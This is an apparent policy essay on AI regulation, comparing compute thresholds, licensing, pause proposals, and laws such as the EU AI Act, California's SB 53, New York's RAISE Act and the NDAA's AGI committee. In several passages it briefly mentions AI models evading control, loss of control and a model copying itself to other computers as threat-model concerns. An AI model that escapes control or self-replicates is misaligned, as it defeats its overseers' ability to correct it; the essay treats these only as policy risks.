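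A computing threshold only determines which developers must obey other rules, based on how much arithmetic went into training a model. A government worried about wrongful arrests would choose which systems to regulate by their use, since even a face-matching program trained with little computing can lead police to arrest the wrong person. A threshold makes sense mainly for a government that expects danger to grow with general ability. A government that feared only hacking could use one as a stopgap, but testing models for hacking ability would be more accurate.

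Monitoring AI-run research means finding out how much of a company's AI research its own models do, and how fast its internal models are improving. METR's staff did this at Anthropic by agreement with the company. If progress stays gradual, a regulator loses little by waiting until a model goes on sale. Waiting is dangerous only if internal models might become far more capable before outsiders see them. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy analyst Dave Kasten, who noted that Anthropic's staff were using Mythos about a month before the government knew it existed.

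The table counts only licences to train or release the most advanced models, because governments license many other uses of technology for ordinary reasons. Requiring permission in advance is worth the delay mostly when a mistake could be irreversible. If a hiring program turns out to be biased, a regulator can order the company to withdraw it and compensate the applicants. A model that helped people make biological weapons could cause irreversible harm without being general, so "general AI alone" is slightly too strong here. OpenAI's policy proposals of June 2026 show how licensing differs from testing. Transformer reports that the company accepted mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI, but said that the center should not be able to "approve or block deployments".

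Present harms give almost no reason for a worldwide halt, because police forces would keep the software they already have. But they can justify a local halt. In 2026 New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on new data centres, which a lawmaker could support because of electricity bills. That June, Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most advanced AI. It said that AI systems able to build better AI systems were not inevitable, but might come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Creating the option would require much less of countries than using it, because they could work out how to check one another's data centres without agreeing to switch anything off.

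A government that dismissed general AI would thus adopt six of the ten measures, while one that took it seriously would have reasons to consider all ten. The count means little because it depends on which measures are listed. But the four extra measures include the most restrictive ones, so the claim that policy would be "almost exactly the same" either way is hard to defend.

### Where the two aims conflict

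The Council's premise could also fail in a more troublesome way if measures against general AI made present harms harder to address. The clearest recent example is the draft Great American AI Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions are adequate. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Transformer, which called it the most serious AI safety bill yet, warned that this ban could block some state laws on child safety without an adequate federal replacement.

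Even several AI safety groups opposed the draft, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The conflict came from the political deal that traded audits for a ban on state laws, and a legislature could pass the audits without the ban. The sponsors describe the later FRONTIER Act as a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk, which sounds narrower.

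Giving a regulator more power creates another conflict. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". Someone mainly worried about an accident in a company's laboratory may not mind, but for someone worried about surveillance or false arrests, the state is one of the main sources of harm. A law that strengthens federal control of AI while exempting federal conduct could make those harms worse.

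Secrecy causes a similar problem. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that Executive Order 14409 makes it easier to introduce licensing later, and called it "egregious" that the administration was classifying details of how the voluntary system would work. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of the flaws a model can exploit would help attackers. But a defendant wrongly identified by software needs to know how often that software makes mistakes. A government could publish error rates and keep working attacks secret, provided the agency in charge does not treat everything as a national security matter.

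Openly released models raise the same problem for auditors. If a model's weights are public, anyone can test it for bias without asking the company's permission. But a government that fears an uncontrollable model wants the weights kept private. It could let approved researchers examine them in a secure place, though the company or agency that approves the researchers may prefer not to choose its harshest critics.

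Privacy conflicts with monitoring for misuse. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users want help with a weapon, and a monitor catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Staff would have to read the conversations of about 100,000 innocent people, roughly a thousand for each user correctly flagged. A government that feared mass casualties might accept this, while one concerned mainly with privacy would not. Taking general AI seriously pushes a government towards more monitoring, so it changes an existing policy as well as adding new ones.

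### How laws define general models

Legislators who want to regulate the most capable models need definitions that courts can apply. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). A developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite exceeding this threshold, and the European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because it has a very large number of users.

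California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law applies to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Obernolte and Trahan's draft uses nearly the same terms and the same figures.

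The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days.

A common rule of thumb shows how large these figures are. If *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training, the number of operations *C* is roughly

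*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations. That is just over the European threshold but only about an eighth of the American one.

| Law or bill | What brings in the stricter duties | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model, presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations | Duties on these models have applied since August 2025 |
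| California's SB 53 | Foundation model above 10²⁶ operations; developer's revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly similar to California's | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | The same figures as California's | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Size of the developer and its spending on AI research | Introduced in July 2026 |

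### What each threshold misses

None of these tests measures danger directly. Each uses something easier to count, and a dangerous system can fall outside it.

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Effort spent on training | Efficient models, and models that do better when given more time to reason |
| Generality | Range of tasks | Specialised systems, however dangerous |
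| Annual revenue | Size of the business | A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet |
| Release to outsiders | Whether other people can use the model | Models that a company keeps for its own research |

Specialised systems can escape both the computing test and the generality test. Training a biological model with 20 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of genetic data would take about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, around a hundredth of the European threshold. Even if training used a hundred times as much computing, a lawyer could argue that a model which only designs proteins was not "designed for generality of output". President Biden's 2023 executive order addressed this by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would just have covered this model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

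A fixed computing threshold becomes less useful as capable general models need less computing to train. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. In three years it would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. New York's original bill explicitly covered some distilled models. Obernolte and Trahan's draft counts the computing used to train and later modify a model, but its definition does not mention the computing used to train the larger model it learned from.

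The number of training operations also does not reflect changes made after training. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its reasoning, but the number of training operations was the same, so a regulator looking only at that number could not have told the two set-ups apart.

The revenue test is easier to fix. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors could train a very large model before earning any revenue, and California's test would exempt it from the heaviest duties. Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the act ties coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development, a test such a company would probably meet.

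For anyone who expects general AI to appear first inside a laboratory, the most serious omission from these rules is models that companies keep for themselves. The European definition excludes models that have not reached the market and are used only for research or prototyping. Obernolte and Trahan's draft defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, although its definition of a safety incident would cover a loss of control before release. California does require large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

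The Pentagon's AI assessments have a similar gap. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that Congress ordered the department to assess its major AI systems, but defined "major" as having at least 500 users a year and excluded systems used only for research, testing or development. This could exempt the department's most powerful system, which might have only thirty users.

Thresholds are still useful despite these gaps, because regulators can count operations before a training run begins, when there is no model to test yet. A threshold is a poor way to decide that a model is safe, but it works reasonably well as a first filter if regulators can also add models below the threshold that do badly on tests, as the European Commission can.

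### Laws and orders that name general AI

American legislators have also named AGI directly, usually with modest consequences. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), which Congress enacted in December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires a committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study whether adversaries are pursuing it, and consider how people could override such systems. An earlier Senate bill, *S. 2604* (2025), would have called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

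Lawfare notes that Congress did not define AGI in the section. This omission would be a serious defect in a law that fined companies for building AGI. It matters less here because the section imposes duties only on the committee's members, who can choose a definition and explain it in their report.

The weaker point is how little the law requires. Basumallik and colleagues note that the committee has no staff or budget and may meet only three or four times before it reports. By 30 June 2026, almost three months after the deadline for setting it up, no public document showed that it existed, though the department did not have to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had asked in March for a briefing on the plans. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, and the section expires at the end of that year.

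Basumallik and colleagues also quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Taking advanced AI seriously can therefore lead a government to build it faster. The Council did not consider that possibility when it compared the policies of governments that did and did not fear superintelligence.

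Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed much stronger duties in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and would fine those who refused at least $1 million a day. The tests would look for loss of control, among other dangers. The bill would also have the department propose ways for Congress to oversee artificial superintelligence. Much of the bill would still be useful against models that hack or help make weapons, but a government would have little reason to plan for superintelligence if it thought it would never come.

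Obernolte and Trahan took the opposite approach. Their draft covers models "evading control" without relying on a definition of AGI, and directs CAISI to assess progress towards "key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence". The Council had asked for something very similar in 2016. The draft also defines acceptable precautions as those that leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test is close to the break-even calculation for preparing early, and auditors would have the same difficulty applying it because nobody knows the probabilities.

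The executive branch has gone furthest in changing its terminology. On 29 September, the White House announced that President Trump had signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that federal agencies are to use the new term, or "SI", in official documents and communications. Technology companies signed a separate accord the same day, which Basu (2026) summarized in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an agreement to press ahead, project optimism and let the companies police themselves.

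Under the order, a program that sorts letters for a tax office counts as Super Intelligence. Officials who want to discuss machines that far exceed the best humans now need another term, or must define what they mean each time. Anyone who counted official uses of the term would conclude that Washington had become preoccupied with such machines, although the order placed no new limits on them.

Congress had moved slowly on binding rules. St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported in mid-September that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon, while the House was about to vote on protecting residents from the cost of data centres. Two days later Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. A new Congress meets in January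 2027. If the FRONTIER Act or the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### How much of the premise survives

The Council was right about a large part of AI policy. A government that thinks general AI is a fantasy should still want bias audits, privacy rules, incident reports, liability, whistleblower protection and tests of models' hacking and weapons-related abilities. Existing models are reason enough for most of these measures, and a government can adopt them without deciding what AGI means.

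The Council supports its premise by arguing that work on present risks prepares a government for larger ones, which is true for some risks. A laboratory that limits what its models can access and monitors them closely is better protected against both an error-prone model and a very capable one. But a ministry could become excellent at auditing hiring software and still not know how to respond to a model that copies itself to other computers.

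The extra measures also differ greatly in how likely general AI must be to justify them, because some are much more burdensome than others. Asking a few large companies how much of their AI research is now done by their models would take little effort, and a government could stop asking at any time, so even a small chance of general AI justifies it. That chance also justifies a computing threshold used only to decide which companies must answer, and some work on how countries could verify a halt.

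A licence that officials can refuse has much greater drawbacks. It delays useful products and gives a few people a power they might use to protect favoured companies. A halt would have even greater drawbacks, and could fail if one country cheated. A government should adopt either measure only if it sees a substantial chance of catastrophe and has good reason to think the measure would reduce that chance.

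Officials who disagree about general AI could therefore agree on most of an AI law, including the duty to report on internal research. They would probably disagree about whether a regulator should have the power to refuse permission to train or release a model. The Council's weaker claim, that fear of superintelligence should not be the main driver of policy, holds for most of the law but not for this power.
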